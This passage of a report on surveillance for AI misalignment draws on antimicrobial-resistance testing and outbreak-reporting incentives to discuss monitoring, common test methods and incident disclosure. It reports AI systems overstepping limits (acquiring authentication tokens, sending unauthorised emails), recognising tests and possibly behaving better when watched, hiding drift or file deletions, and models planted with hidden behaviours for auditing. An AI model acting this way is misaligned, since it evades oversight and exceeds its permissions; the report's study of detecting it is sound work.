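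Developers also monitor their own staff's use of new models. Anthropic automatically reviews internal work with its coding agent, Claude Code, after the event, according to its February 2026 risk report. NDTV reported that during internal pilot use of Claude Opus 4.6, the company saw the model aggressively acquiring authentication tokens, which give access to accounts and systems, and in rare cases sending unauthorised emails. NDTV gave no counts for either behaviour.

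None of this helps where monitoring is switched off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an internal setting that disabled blocking and logging for about 50,000 contractors, so their exchanges with the model never reached a reviewer. Anthropic could examine them later only because the raw transcripts still existed. The concern was misuse by the contractors, but the same gap could have hidden misalignment.

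### Whether monitored models behave better

Low failure counts could be misleading if models behave well because they detect that they are being observed. There is good evidence that models can recognise standard tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work, it labelled at least 98.9% of the records from each group of standard tests as tests. It also labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled involved schoolwork or users trying out the model.

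GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows a similar difference. It mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in 26.8% of tests for scheming, but in only 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of replayed ones. Counts from real or replayed conversations are therefore probably much less distorted than counts from standard tests. This evidence covers only what the model wrote down, and suspecting a test is not quite the same as knowing about a monitor.

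The danger is a model that can tell where monitoring stops. If a model assumes that it is always watched and behaves well everywhere as a result, its users are no worse off. The contractors' exchanges are one example of a gap in monitoring. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers another, an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). A developer could review stored records from places without a live monitor and compare the failure rate with that for similar monitored work. For low-risk tasks, it could switch the live monitor on and off at random, so that differences in the work don't bias the comparison.

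## Common test methods across laboratories

A difference in failure rates between two companies' models means little if the companies measured the rates differently. Laboratories that test for antimicrobial resistance face the same problem, because two of them can test the same bacterium and disagree on whether it is resistant.

Many laboratories use disc diffusion. A technician spreads bacteria over a plate of growth medium, puts a small disc of antibiotic on it, and the next day measures the clear zone where nothing has grown. A wide zone means the drug works well. The width also depends on the amount of drug in the disc, the density of the bacteria, the medium and the temperature, so laboratories follow a fixed procedure for all of these.

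Laboratories can reach opposite conclusions from identical measurements if they use different breakpoints. Breakpoints are the cut-off values that separate susceptible from resistant bacteria, often with an intermediate category between them. The two most widely used sets come from EUCAST in Europe and CLSI, the American standards body that CDC's gonorrhoea project follows. In *Impact of CLSI and EUCAST breakpoint discrepancies on reporting of antimicrobial susceptibility*, Cusack, Ashley and colleagues (2019) applied both sets to 208 isolates of *Klebsiella pneumoniae* from a laboratory in Laos. They found that 13.9% were resistant to ciprofloxacin by CLSI's 2018 breakpoints and 37.5% by EUCAST's.

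### How a new breakpoint creates a false trend

Standards bodies revise breakpoints as they learn more about how drugs behave in the body and how patients fare. *Breakpoint drift* (Sallam, 2025) compares CLSI's 2015 and 2025 tables. For the group of bacteria that includes *E. coli*, a 21 mm zone around a ciprofloxacin disc counted as susceptible in the 2015 table but counts as resistant in the 2025 table.

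*Change of Antibiotic Susceptibility Testing Guidelines from CLSI to EUCAST* (Wolfensberger, Sax and colleagues, 2013) measured the effect of such a change at a Zurich hospital, whose laboratory switched to EUCAST's breakpoints on 1 July 2011. For *Enterobacter cloacae* and the drug cefepime, the zone required for a susceptible result rose from 18 to 24 mm. An isolate with a 20 mm zone would have counted as susceptible in June but not in July. The table shows the share of isolates that counted as susceptible.

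| Bacterium and drug | Year before, old breakpoints | Year after, new breakpoints | Year after, old breakpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Enterobacter cloacae*, cefepime | 97.3% | 90.5% | 97.0% |
| *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, meropenem | 79.7% | 78.3% | 88.1% |

The susceptibility of *Enterobacter* to cefepime barely changed between the two annual reports, but under the new breakpoints the reported share of non-susceptible isolates rose from 2.7% to 9.5%. A false trend like this can lead doctors to use stronger antibiotics that they should be saving. In the second row, the new breakpoints hid a real improvement.

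Wolfensberger and colleagues could separate the two effects because the laboratory had recorded the diameter of every inhibition zone as well as the susceptibility category. Sallam recommends labelling each result with the version of the breakpoints used to classify it, and retesting old isolates where laboratories have kept them.

### Checking the laboratories

Laboratories check their own work with reference strains, which are bacteria whose correct results are known. If a reference strain gives the wrong result, something is wrong with the materials or the method.

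External quality assessment checks whether laboratories agree with one another by sending them all the same samples without the answers. In 2025, organisers sent six strains to 977 laboratories in 29 countries, according to ECDC's *‘Summary report on EARS-Net EQA 2025’ published* (2026), a notice from the European Union's disease control agency. The laboratories that replied got 94.4% of the susceptibility results right. They reported resistance that wasn't there in 2.6% of results and missed resistance in 3.0%, which is the more dangerous mistake because a doctor may then prescribe a drug that won't work. But for seven of the 86 combinations of strain and drug, no more than 80% of answers were correct.

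Some schemes also check whether a laboratory gets the same result when it tests the same strain more than once. The 2025 European panel for gonorrhoea had ten isolates, including one strain three times and two others twice, according to ECDC's *Euro-GASP external quality assessment scheme for Neisseria gonorrhoeae antimicrobial susceptibility testing*.

A scheme that grades laboratories needs an agreed correct answer for each test. In an African scheme, five to ten referee laboratories test each sample first, and the organisers grade a result only if at least 80% of the referees agree on it. Perovic, van der Puije and colleagues (2026) report in *Laboratory performance of antimicrobial susceptibility testing for GLASS pathogens* that a correct answer earns four points, a false report of resistance earns one, and a missed resistance earns none. Participants averaged 73% between 2021 and 2025,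 and weak results early in the scheme improved. South Korea's scheme sends strains every quarter and sets a pass mark of 90%. A centre that fails must find the cause and report what it has done about it, according to *Performance of a quality control center supporting national antimicrobial resistance surveillance*.

Unusual results go to a reference laboratory. This matters because, in the English figures on ceftriaxone, most of the alarming results that local laboratories had not sent on were mistakes.

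Many countries still lack parts of this system. Of the 104 countries that sent resistance data to WHO for 2023, 48 reported having all the core components WHO recommends. These include adherence to international testing standards and quality assurance for both the national reference laboratory and the wider network.

### A fixed harness for AI

AI testers use a harness, which is software that puts questions to a model and scores the answers. In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) ran one small open-weight model through three widely used harnesses with the same nominal settings. The scores differed by as much as 21.7 points on a test of truthfulness and 22.7 on a test of social bias. The harnesses measured different things under the same test name; on the truthfulness test, for example, one compared how likely the model was to write each full answer, and another compared how likely it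 was to write each of the letters A to D.

Laboratories that use the same harness can still get different results, because testers choose the wording of the prompt, the randomness of the answers, the number of worked examples and the scoring method. Li and colleagues tried 48 combinations of these choices on three small models. On a test of whether models refuse harmless requests, different combinations produced every possible ranking of the three. A company could probably have chosen reasonable-looking settings that ranked its own model first.

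Government AI institutes have begun to agree on test settings. Their international network, NAAIMES, has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) describes the network's third joint test. In the cybersecurity part, the British, Australian and EU teams used a shared baseline of ten attempts per task, with the same tools and the same limit on the text a model could process. They then changed one setting at a time. Removing a tool or rewording the agent's instructions made no significant difference, but more randomness made one of the two models tested perform worse.

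Even with fixed settings, a model may give different results each time it is tested. On one set of 79 tasks, one model solved 45 in some attempts but not in others. Testers therefore need to run each task more than once, just as the gonorrhoea panel needs duplicates.

Repeating a test a few times can seem to reduce error more than it does. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) reports that a safety score from one run typically differed from the average of ten runs by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, while a score from nine runs was within 0.9 points of that average. The nine runs were among the ten, so the two scores were bound to be close. If runs are independent, the error should shrink with the square root of their number, so a score from nine new runs would typically be about 3 points from the true average.

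A harness can also produce results that don't apply to the deployed product. Most harnesses reach a model through its API, the interface for programmers, while most people use an app that may add web search and other features. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) found that the model's output changed depending on whether it was reached through the API or the app, and on whether it had access to search. Surveillance of a deployed product should therefore test the model through that product.

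### Agreed cut-offs and consistent judges

AI has no equivalent of a breakpoint for misalignment, and another part of the joint exercise showed why it needs one. The institutes tested two agents on fraud and leaks of private information in nine languages. People and two judge models then marked each record as a pass or a fail. One judge model disagreed with the people on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%.

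Some of these disagreements were about what counts as a failure. When an agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question, people failed it for partial compliance, but some judge models passed it because it hadn't finished the task. People also disagreed with one another, for example about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. Seah and colleagues recommend settling such questions for each task before the test.

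A shared severity scale would help. Besides a verdict, it should include separate notes on details such as how far the agent got, whether anyone can undo the damage, and whether the agent hid it. Like the zone widths in Zurich, these notes would let anyone recalculate the old figures without rereading the transcripts if the institutes later moved the line between minor and serious.

The choice of judge model also affects the result. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) had four models judge one another's medical answers. After adjusting for each judge's overall strictness, it found that judges favoured models from their own provider, and that the apparent safety ranking changed when same-provider verdicts were excluded. The size of the bias is uncertain with so few judges, but the bias is easy to avoid.

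In July 2026 the network published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026), which builds on draft guidance from NIST. It tells evaluators to use the same scoring criteria and graders for every model, and to check automatic graders against human judgements on a representative sample. This is a reasonable start on common methods, but it mainly covers tests of what a model can do. It leaves out agents and "propensity evaluations", which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, though surveillance for misalignment needs both.

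### Reference models and blind transcripts

*AuditBench* (2026) is the closest thing AI has to a collection of reference strains. It is a set of 56 language models that researchers trained to have hidden behaviours and, in some cases, not to confess to them. Because the researchers know what is wrong with each model, they can measure how often an auditing method finds it. Tools that did well on their own often failed to help an automated investigator that could choose among several. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour, so a laboratory that finds every fault planted one way may miss faults planted another way. Nobody knows how closely planted faults resemble those that arise by accident, whereas a reference strain of bacteria can come from a real patient.

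No published exercise quite matches the blind panels of bacteria. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own misalignment tests on the other's public models, but the tests differed, so the results couldn't show whether the two companies would score the same transcript alike. The institutes' joint exercise came closer. But Singapore ran the main tests and the other institutes mostly scored different languages, so the disagreement rates compare people with judge models, not institutes with each other. It is also doubtful that the scoring was blind, because Seah and colleagues write both that scorers could refer to the judge models' verdicts and that the verdicts were kept on a separate sheet to avoid influencing them.

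A proper panel would be cheap, because copying transcripts costs nothing. An organiser could send the same 100 transcripts to every developer and institute, including some duplicates, some that show ordinary mistakes and some from models with planted faults. Each laboratory would score them by its usual method. As in the African scheme, the organiser should penalise missing a real case more than raising a false alarm.

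Referees would be a weaker safeguard for AI than for bacteria, because similar judge models may share mistakes. When a transcript contains a planted fault, the organiser knows the right answer without relying on referees. The African scheme would leave transcripts ungraded when referees disagree, but for AI these transcripts deserve attention because they show where the case definition is unclear.

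AI also lacks a reference laboratory for disputed cases. In the joint exercise, the institutes settled borderline cases by discussion, which works when colleagues are reviewing a few hundred tasks. Settling a dispute between a developer and an outside researcher would require a body with the full transcript, access to the exact model version, and no stake in the outcome. A national AI institute could fill this role if developers agreed to supply the models.

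### An instrument for measuring drift

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, October 2026) applied several of these ideas to a single test. Kaplan set out to detect changes in a model's tendencies after further training, and to state how small a change the test could detect.

The test has three sets of prompts. Thirty questions cover whether the model would take more resources or access than its task needs, and another thirty cover whether it would accept being stopped or modified. Each of these 60 questions has six wordings. The third set is 35 harmful requests. Another model classifies the answers, and drift is the change in the percentage classified as aligned.

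Kaplan first put every question to the same model twice to check that the instrument reads zero when nothing has changed. On the questions about resources, the two readings typically differed by about 3 percentage points, and the signed differences averaged 0.6 points over 40 such comparisons. Most of the noise came from the models' randomness, while the classifier contributed 2% to 16%. Better precision therefore requires more questions rather than a better classifier, and halving the smallest detectable drift takes four times as many questions.

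To calibrate the instrument, Kaplan trained copies of two small open-weight models on 6,000 medical answers, varying the share that was subtly harmful. The table shows how far the copies of Qwen3.5-9B drifted on the questions about resources, in percentage points, relative to a copy trained only on correct advice. Kaplan tested these copies both with and without written reasoning before each answer.

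| Harmful share of training answers | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

Two laboratories using different reasoning settings could test the copy in the 75% row and disagree by 29 points, with one reporting no drift at all. The reasoning setting is as much a part of the method as the amount of drug in a disc, and Kaplan recommends testing with both settings. Readings of the same unmodified model also varied by up to about 3 points between servers.

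With reasoning on, the instrument could reliably detect a drift of about 3 points on the questions about resources. With reasoning off, or on the other model, this detection limit was between 6.5 and 11 points, so the −4.7 in the first row may be noise. On harmful requests, the limit was between 11 and 23 points. Rare failures occur at rates far below these limits. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a rate of 0.4% from 0.9% would require about 4,000 independent replies from each model.

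Kaplan compares the known doses to the weights used to check a laboratory scale. The comparison is loose because the dose is an amount of harmful training data, and nobody knows how much misalignment a given amount should produce. The doses show that the instrument responds to a real change, but not that a reading of −30 is twice as bad as one of −15.

Kaplan also argues that the judge needn't be more capable than the model, because its biases cancel when it scores the model before and after a change. This is convincing when one laboratory follows one model over time, unless the judge can't detect any of the change. The argument doesn't extend to comparisons between laboratories that use different judges. The experiments also leave out closed models and developers' own updates, which surveillance would most need to cover.

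### Keeping a fixed test useful

A serious objection to any common test for AI is that it won't stay valid for long. Developers may train on the questions, deliberately or because copies end up in the training data. Models can also recognise many tests, as GPT-5.2 did. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, cited in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), concludes that they change their behaviour accordingly. Judges rated Kaplan's questions six out of seven for how much they looked like a test. The questions that looked most like tests showed no less drift than the others, but that doesn't rule out a model that hides its drift on purpose.

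Replacing the whole test every few months would avoid some of this but make it impossible to track trends. Even changes to the quality checks on laboratories can produce false trends. In one German scheme, the failure rate for susceptibility testing rose from 1.3% to 4.5% after the organisers changed the requirements, according to *External quality assessment schemes in bacteriology support public health in Germany*.

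A better answer is to keep a stable core of questions and add a second set that changes each round. The African scheme similarly keeps its marking rules and changes the bacteria. For AI, the organiser would keep both sets private, then publish the changing set after use so that outsiders could inspect it.

The organiser would also need to know whether the new questions are as hard as the core ones. It could give both sets to an open-weight model that it has stored and never updates, which would serve as a reference strain. Suppose this model gives aligned answers to 90% of the questions in each set, while a developer's latest model does so for 96% of the core questions and 88% of the new ones. With 500 questions in each set, chance would rarely produce such a gap, and the most likely explanation is that the developer's model has learned the core questions.

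This check can't catch a model that recognises both parts as tests and behaves well on both. Kaplan suggests drawing questions unpredictably from real use, and reading the model's internal activations where testers have access. The changing part should therefore ideally include replayed conversations from real users, though these are harder to standardise.

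## Getting those who see failures to report them

Common test methods can't help with a case that nobody reports. A developer, a business customer, an employee or a user may be the only one to notice a new failure, and any of them may prefer to keep quiet.

### The reporter's calculation

Governments that find an outbreak also have to decide whether to report it. The International Health Regulations require them to tell WHO about events that could become international emergencies, but delays are common. Lencucha and Bandara (2021) argue in *Trust, risk, and the challenge of information sharing during a health emergency* that silence can be rational. During the SARS outbreak of 2003, hotels in China lost 80% of their guests. After the H1N1 flu outbreak of 2009, Mexico's exports of fresh and chilled pork to Japan fell by more than 60%. Kenya lost tourists who feared an Ebola outbreak far away.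 WHO advises against excessive restrictions, but over 30% of governments broke its travel recommendations during the Ebola epidemic.

A company that reports an AI failure risks lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation. In return it may get help with the problem, credit for honesty, and less blame if the facts would have come out anyway. Suppose that public knowledge of the failure costs the company *C*, that reporting it first brings a benefit *B*, and that the company pays an extra penalty *P* if someone else exposes what it concealed. If the chance of exposure is *q*, a silent company expects to lose *q*(*C* + *P*), while one that reports loses *C* − *B*. Reporting is cheaper when

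q > (C − B) / (C + P)

The table uses invented figures, in millions of dollars.

| Situation | C | B | P | Reporting pays if the chance of exposure is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 1 | 5 | 60% |
| More help for those who report | 10 | 4 | 5 | 40% |
| Less legal risk | 5 | 1 | 5 | 40% |
| Heavier penalty for concealment | 10 | 1 | 15 | 36% |

Outside detection raises *q*. One source of it is the Canadian-led Global Public Health Intelligence Network, which searches news sources for signs of outbreaks and issued the first alert about SARS. ProMED, a non-profit network, was among the first to notice the outbreak in Wuhan, and Médecins Sans Frontières shared information about Ebola in Guinea.

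With AI, the chance of exposure depends on the type of failure. A developer gains little by keeping quiet when its model deletes users' files, because users will complain in public anyway, but a model's hidden disobedience may never come to light. Developers acting out of self-interest are therefore least likely to report the failures that outsiders would struggle most to find.

### Meningitis reports from 54 African countries

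In *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks*, Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani (2014) studied what happened when the benefits and drawbacks of reporting changed. They collected the meningitis case counts that 54 African countries reported to WHO between 1966 and 2002.

In 1987 meningitis broke out during the Hajj, the annual pilgrimage to Mecca. Saudi Arabia then required all pilgrims to be vaccinated against it. The vaccine cost $55, more than many could afford. Saudi officials reportedly concentrated on travellers from countries where the disease was common, so a government that reported cases could make the journey harder for its own citizens. After a large epidemic in 1996, WHO gave governments a reason to report cases. It set up a group to supply subsidised vaccine to countries that could show that weekly cases in a district had passed an epidemic threshold.

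Laxminarayan and colleagues measured how the share of countries reporting any cases changed from year to year. They compared the years under each policy with 1980 to 1987, and used the older data only to sort countries by how much meningitis they had reported. They used measles as a control because neither policy concerned it.

| Change in the yearly trend, in percentage points | Saudi vaccine rule, 1989–1995 | Vaccine supply, 1997–2002 |
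|---|---|---|
| Meningitis | −5.0 | +6.2 |
| Measles | −1.6 | −0.4 |
| Meningitis relative to measles | −3.4 | +6.6 |

The changes for measles could be due to chance. After the researchers adjust for them, the rise in meningitis reporting is still clear, but the evidence for the earlier fall becomes weak.

Most of the fall in reports came from countries outside the "meningitis belt", a group of 21 countries with a history of epidemics. Governments inside the belt could not credibly claim to have no cases, so they had less to gain from not reporting them. This pattern also counts against the idea that the Saudi rule reduced the disease itself by getting more people vaccinated, because reports should then have fallen in the worst-affected countries too.

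The authors caution that a study of this kind can't prove causation. WHO introduced a standard reporting method along with the vaccine scheme, and that alone could have increased reporting. They reply that better procedures should have increased reporting most inside the belt, but the rise was larger outside it. Their comparison for the Saudi rule is less convincing. Reporting fell faster under the rule in countries with Muslim populations than in others, but the number of observations implies that there were only six other countries. The measure of reporting is also crude, because it counts a country as reporting even if it reported only a handful of cases, too few to qualify for vaccine. The study is reasonable evidence that an offer of help increases reporting, and weaker evidence that the Saudi rule suppressed it.

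The total number of reported cases did not fall significantly after 1988, probably because the countries that stopped reporting had few cases to report. If regulators punish AI companies that report failures, they could similarly miss the small, early cases while the total still looks normal.

To help those who report an AI failure, a national AI institute could lend engineers to reproduce it, or a developer could give priority to customers who send in full transcripts. The help has to arrive quickly. Lencucha and Bandara suggest a fund for countries that report outbreaks, but note that an existing World Bank fund released money late during COVID-19.

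Reporters also need to trust the people who receive their data. Indonesia stopped sharing samples of the H5N1 flu virus after it learned that drug companies were patenting modified strains. A business might likewise stop sharing transcripts if a developer used them to train a competing product.

### Hospitals that report on one another

Many people who carry resistant bacteria have no symptoms, so hospitals find them only by screening. Suppose two hospitals each have 100 carriers, and one screens every patient while the other screens only a fifth of them. The first will report about 100 carriers and the second about 20, so the more careful hospital will look five times worse.

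*Using hospital network-based surveillance for antimicrobial resistance as a more robust alternative* (Donker, Smieszek and colleagues, 2019) proposes that hospitals instead screen new patients who were recently in another hospital. Each carrier they find counts against the previous hospital. The screening hospital loses nothing by finding cases, and paying it for each one would give it a reason to look. The previous hospital can't improve its figures by testing less, so it has to prevent infections.

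The researchers used 2014–15 records from all 155 English hospital trusts, the organisations that run hospitals, to test whether this could work. About 1.2 million of the 15.7 million admissions followed a discharge from a different trust within the previous year. The researchers counted a trust as covered if reporting trusts received at least 1,000 of its former patients a year. By this standard, 41 trusts (26%) could cover all 155.

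So few reporting trusts are enough because patients often move between trusts. On average, about 7,800 of a trust's former patients turned up at other trusts during the year, and even the least connected trust had 1,216. To cover a trust, the reporting trusts together needed to receive only 1,000 of its former patients. Some large trusts receive patients from many places, and four could each cover six others alone.

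The number of trusts needed depends heavily on how they are chosen. Donker and colleagues needed 41 when they used an algorithm that repeatedly added whichever trust would bring the most others into coverage. When they started with the trusts that received the most patients, they needed 101, because many of these received patients from the same places. With random selection, they needed a median of 134.

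This calculation used admissions records, and no hospital screened anyone for it. People who return to hospital are more likely to be carriers, and some will have picked up the bacteria at home between stays. Counting only patients discharged within the previous week would reduce that error, but would leave 78% fewer patients to test. If there are penalties, Donker and colleagues would count only newly discovered carriers, so that a hospital isn't punished for warning others about its carriers.

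### Deployers that report on developers

In an AI version of this scheme, businesses would report failures in models they bought. These businesses may well hear about failures before the developer does. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a European survey in which 81% of consumers who had problems with products complained to the retailer or service provider, 26% to the manufacturer and 10% to a government agency.

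Suppose 60 deployers each review 1,000 randomly chosen agent tasks a month and send the results to a neutral body, which pools them by model version. A model that handles half of the tasks gets 30,000 reviews, enough for a 95% chance of catching a failure that occurs once in 10,000 tasks. A model with a 2% share gets 1,200 reviews, which give an 11% chance. The organiser should therefore look for deployers that use the less common models. As with the English trusts, recruiting the largest participants first would be a poor strategy.

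Reporting is harder to separate from blame for AI deployers than for hospitals. A hospital didn't cause an infection that a patient already had on arrival, but a deployer writes the model's instructions and chooses its tools, so it may have contributed to the failure. It could leave an embarrassing system prompt out of the report, or not report the failure. The neutral body should therefore require the prompt and the list of tools, then rerun the task with another deployer's settings to see whether the model still fails.

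Commercial interests could also bias the reports. Some companies develop their own models and also sell access to other developers' models, so they could gain by publicising a competitor's failures and overlooking their own. A large customer could threaten to report a failure while negotiating a price, and one with a generous discount might keep quiet. Hospitals have rivals too, and Donker and colleagues expect competition over rankings to encourage them to join. But biased reports may be harder to check for AI than for hospitals, because a laboratory can retest a patient, while people and judge models often disagree about whether a transcript shows a failure.

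Several safeguards would make manipulation harder. If the neutral body chooses which sessions a deployer reviews and collects the clean results too, the deployer can't send in only the worst cases. Giving reviewers some transcripts with known answers, without telling them which ones, would reveal who is too harsh or too lenient. The body could also require confirmation from a deployer with no competing product before it publishes anything about a model.

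### WHO's channel for new kinds of resistance

Pooled monthly figures are too slow for reporting the first case of something new. In 2018 WHO launched a separate channel for such cases, GLASS-EAR (EAR stands for emerging antimicrobial resistance). According to WHO's *GLASS-EAR* page, national resistance surveillance officials can post reports, as can other groups that might discover new resistance in bacteria or fungi. The reports go to a defined community that includes all WHO member states (even those outside the main surveillance system), WHO's partner laboratories, surveillance networks, research institutions with good data, and national contact points for the International Health Regulations. Members discuss how serious an event is and what to do about it.

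They have used it sparingly. The table combines figures from two WHO reports, the *GLASS 2020 report* (2020) and the *Global antimicrobial resistance and use surveillance system report 2021* (2021). The 2021 report's text and table give different figures for part of the 2020 split.

| Where the event came from | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| National contact points for GLASS | 3 | 1 |
| Contact points for the International Health Regulations | 8 | 4 or 5 |
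| WHO's own scanning of outside sources | 6 | 3 or 4 |
| Total | 17 | 9 |

WHO confirmed 14 of the 17 events in 2019, including two cases of extensively drug-resistant gonorrhoea. It formally assessed the risk of four and published two in its public outbreak news. It confirmed all three events from the GLASS contact points and four of the six it found by scanning. The pandemic may explain the drop in 2020. Nobody knows how many events went unreported, so these figures can't measure what share the channel catches, but WHO would have missed many events if it had relied on the GLASS contact points alone.

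WHO also used the channel in early 2024 to ask countries about a strain of *Klebsiella* that can cause severe infections in healthy people and that increasingly carried genes for resistance to last-line antibiotics. Live Science's *Dangerous strains of 'hypervirulent' superbug detected in US and 15 other countries* reports that 43 countries and territories answered and that 16 of them had found hypervirulent *Klebsiella*. eHealth's *K. Pneumoniae* reports that WHO asked 124 countries, which would mean about two-thirds didn't reply. WHO still learned that the strain had reached all six of its regions, and it assessed the global risk as moderate, according to Scimex's *Warning issued as superbug resistant to last-line antibiotics found* (2024).

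An AI channel of this kind could admit developers, national institutes, large deployers and independent researchers. Someone with a single strange transcript could ask whether anyone else had seen the same thing, which would help with failures that look like one-off mistakes to each company on its own. The organiser should also search for cases and send out questions, because WHO's experience suggests that few members will post unprompted. If attackers could exploit a failure, the organiser would have to restrict the details to a smaller group.

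### Why companies keep incidents to themselves

Sean McGregor founded the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and expected companies and governments to build linked collections of their own. Eight years after he began, this has mostly not happened. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) blames liability law. A plaintiff has to establish a harm to win damages, and a company's honest internal account of what went wrong would help the plaintiff do so. Plaintiffs in American lawsuits can often demand such records, so the companies that best understand their failures have the strongest reason not to write them down.

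The legal risk is growing. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and about 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending. McGregor notes that many companies do collect user complaints, bug reports and flagged flaws, which serve some of the same purpose without being labelled "harm" or "incident". His account is based on long experience rather than a survey of companies, but it is consistent with what one would expect from the reporting calculation.

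He advises companies to have their in-house lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing liability. This might make a company's own product safer, but others would learn very little from it. A requirement to check a folder before deleting it doesn't show how often an agent deleted the wrong one, or whether it hid the mistake.

McGregor advises governments to start with security incidents, because agencies and companies already have ways to share information about software vulnerabilities. That would be easier politically, but it would cover only some kinds of misalignment. A model collecting login tokens without permission would probably count as a security incident, while a model flattering a vulnerable user would not. McGregor hopes governments will broaden what they collect later. He also wants a blameless culture like aviation's, in which people treat a first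 failure as a chance to learn.

Company filings give some idea of how little firms now volunteer. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared these filings with incidents from three public databases in *Whose Risks Count?*. They found 1,901 incidents where a company involved had filed both before and after the incident. They then used language models to sort the incidents and the disclosed risks into the same 24 types.

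| Whether the company disclosed the type of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only afterwards | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only beforehand | 7 | 0.4% |
| Never | 950 | 50.0% |

Even these figures overstate how much the companies disclosed, because they count a general warning about a type of risk as disclosure. Companies reported only 33 of the actual incidents, or 1.7%, in their filings. Where they had already warned of the risk, they usually left the warning unchanged or revised it without adding anything relevant.

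Companies' filings covered the type of risk involved in 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but in only 2% of cases involving harms like disinformation or concentrated power. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that a harm reaches the filings mainly when someone can make the company pay for it. Companies had disclosed the type of risk beforehand in 58% of incidents where they provided the AI system, but in 24% where they only deployed it. This is a concern for any scheme that relies on deployers, since many of them may not see tracking a model's failures as their job.

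Disclosure is improving. The share of incidents whose risk type was never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But the study leaves out private companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet. Failing to disclose an incident doesn't necessarily break the law, because one chatbot failure may not matter to investors in a very large company.

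Companies can also be penalized for failing to disclose problems. Allmendinger and colleagues cite cases where companies misled investors by omitting events that had happened or describing them as mere possibilities. Facebook agreed to pay $100 million over how it described the risk that others would misuse its users' data, and Yahoo's successor paid $35 million for failing to disclose a data breach. Penalties like these make up *P* in the reporting calculation, and they encourage reporting only if someone eventually discovers what was withheld.

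### Confidential reporting and legal protection

Legal protection can reduce *C* instead. According to Wei and Heim, the most admired model is the Aviation Safety Reporting System in the United States. Pilots and other aviation staff report to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines. NASA removes identifying details, and with some exceptions the aviation regulator can't use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975.

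Copying aviation's reporting rules doesn't guarantee the same result. American railways got a similar scheme, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. An AI scheme could have the same problems, because developers compete fiercely, already hold back technical details, and have almost no labour unions, which help to run some of aviation's other reporting programmes.

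Wei and Heim also warn against using one system both to learn from failures and to punish them, because the threat of a fine discourages voluntary reports. They suggest separate systems. A confidential channel could collect the details needed to understand a failure, while regulators enforce the duty to report serious harm. The confidentiality rules would have to prevent a company from hiding a serious incident by reporting it through the confidential channel.

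Near misses would be a good place to start. An agent that tries to delete a customer's database but lacks permission has done no damage, so there is little to sue over. Near misses are also far more common than serious harm. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. Reporting a near miss still carries some legal risk, because a plaintiff in a later case could use the report to show that the company knew of the danger. A law could bar that use of near-miss reports while leaving victims of actual harm free to sue.

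### Employees and embedded evaluators

A company's staff may want to report a failure that their managers would rather keep quiet. Wei and Heim say that fear of exposure and reprisal is a main reason individuals don't report, and that it persists even when reports are anonymous. Anonymity also makes follow-up difficult, because an investigator who can't contact the reporter may never get the system prompt or the tool log. Confidential reporting, where the recipient knows the reporter's name but keeps it from the employer, seems better suited to AI.

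Whoever receives the reports must be able to keep a promise of confidentiality. Lencucha and Bandara wrote in 2021 that WHO had to tell governments which outside sources had informed it about an outbreak, which could expose those sources to punishment. An AI institute that had to name its sources to developers would probably hear from few of their employees.

Whistleblower protection helps most when it covers ordinary early warnings. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, bars developers from retaliating against certain safety staff who report a substantial danger of catastrophe or a breach of that law. An engineer who notices that an agent sometimes hides file deletions may not be able to show either, but surveillance depends on getting such reports long before anyone could call the problem catastrophic.

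Outside evaluators can work inside a company without depending on it for their careers. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff from METR, a non-profit evaluator, access similar to its own employees'. It compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

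OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Unlike bank examiners, who have legal authority, these evaluators work by agreement with the companies they assess.

Embedded evaluators could change what companies report. In the first row of the earlier table, a company is better off reporting a failure once the chance of exposure passes 60%. If evaluators had a 70% chance of finding and publishing a failure, the company would be better off reporting it first. If redactions and delays cut that chance to 35%, it would be better off staying silent. The agreements would therefore be more useful for surveillance if they set a maximum delay and let evaluators publish how many redactions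 the company required.

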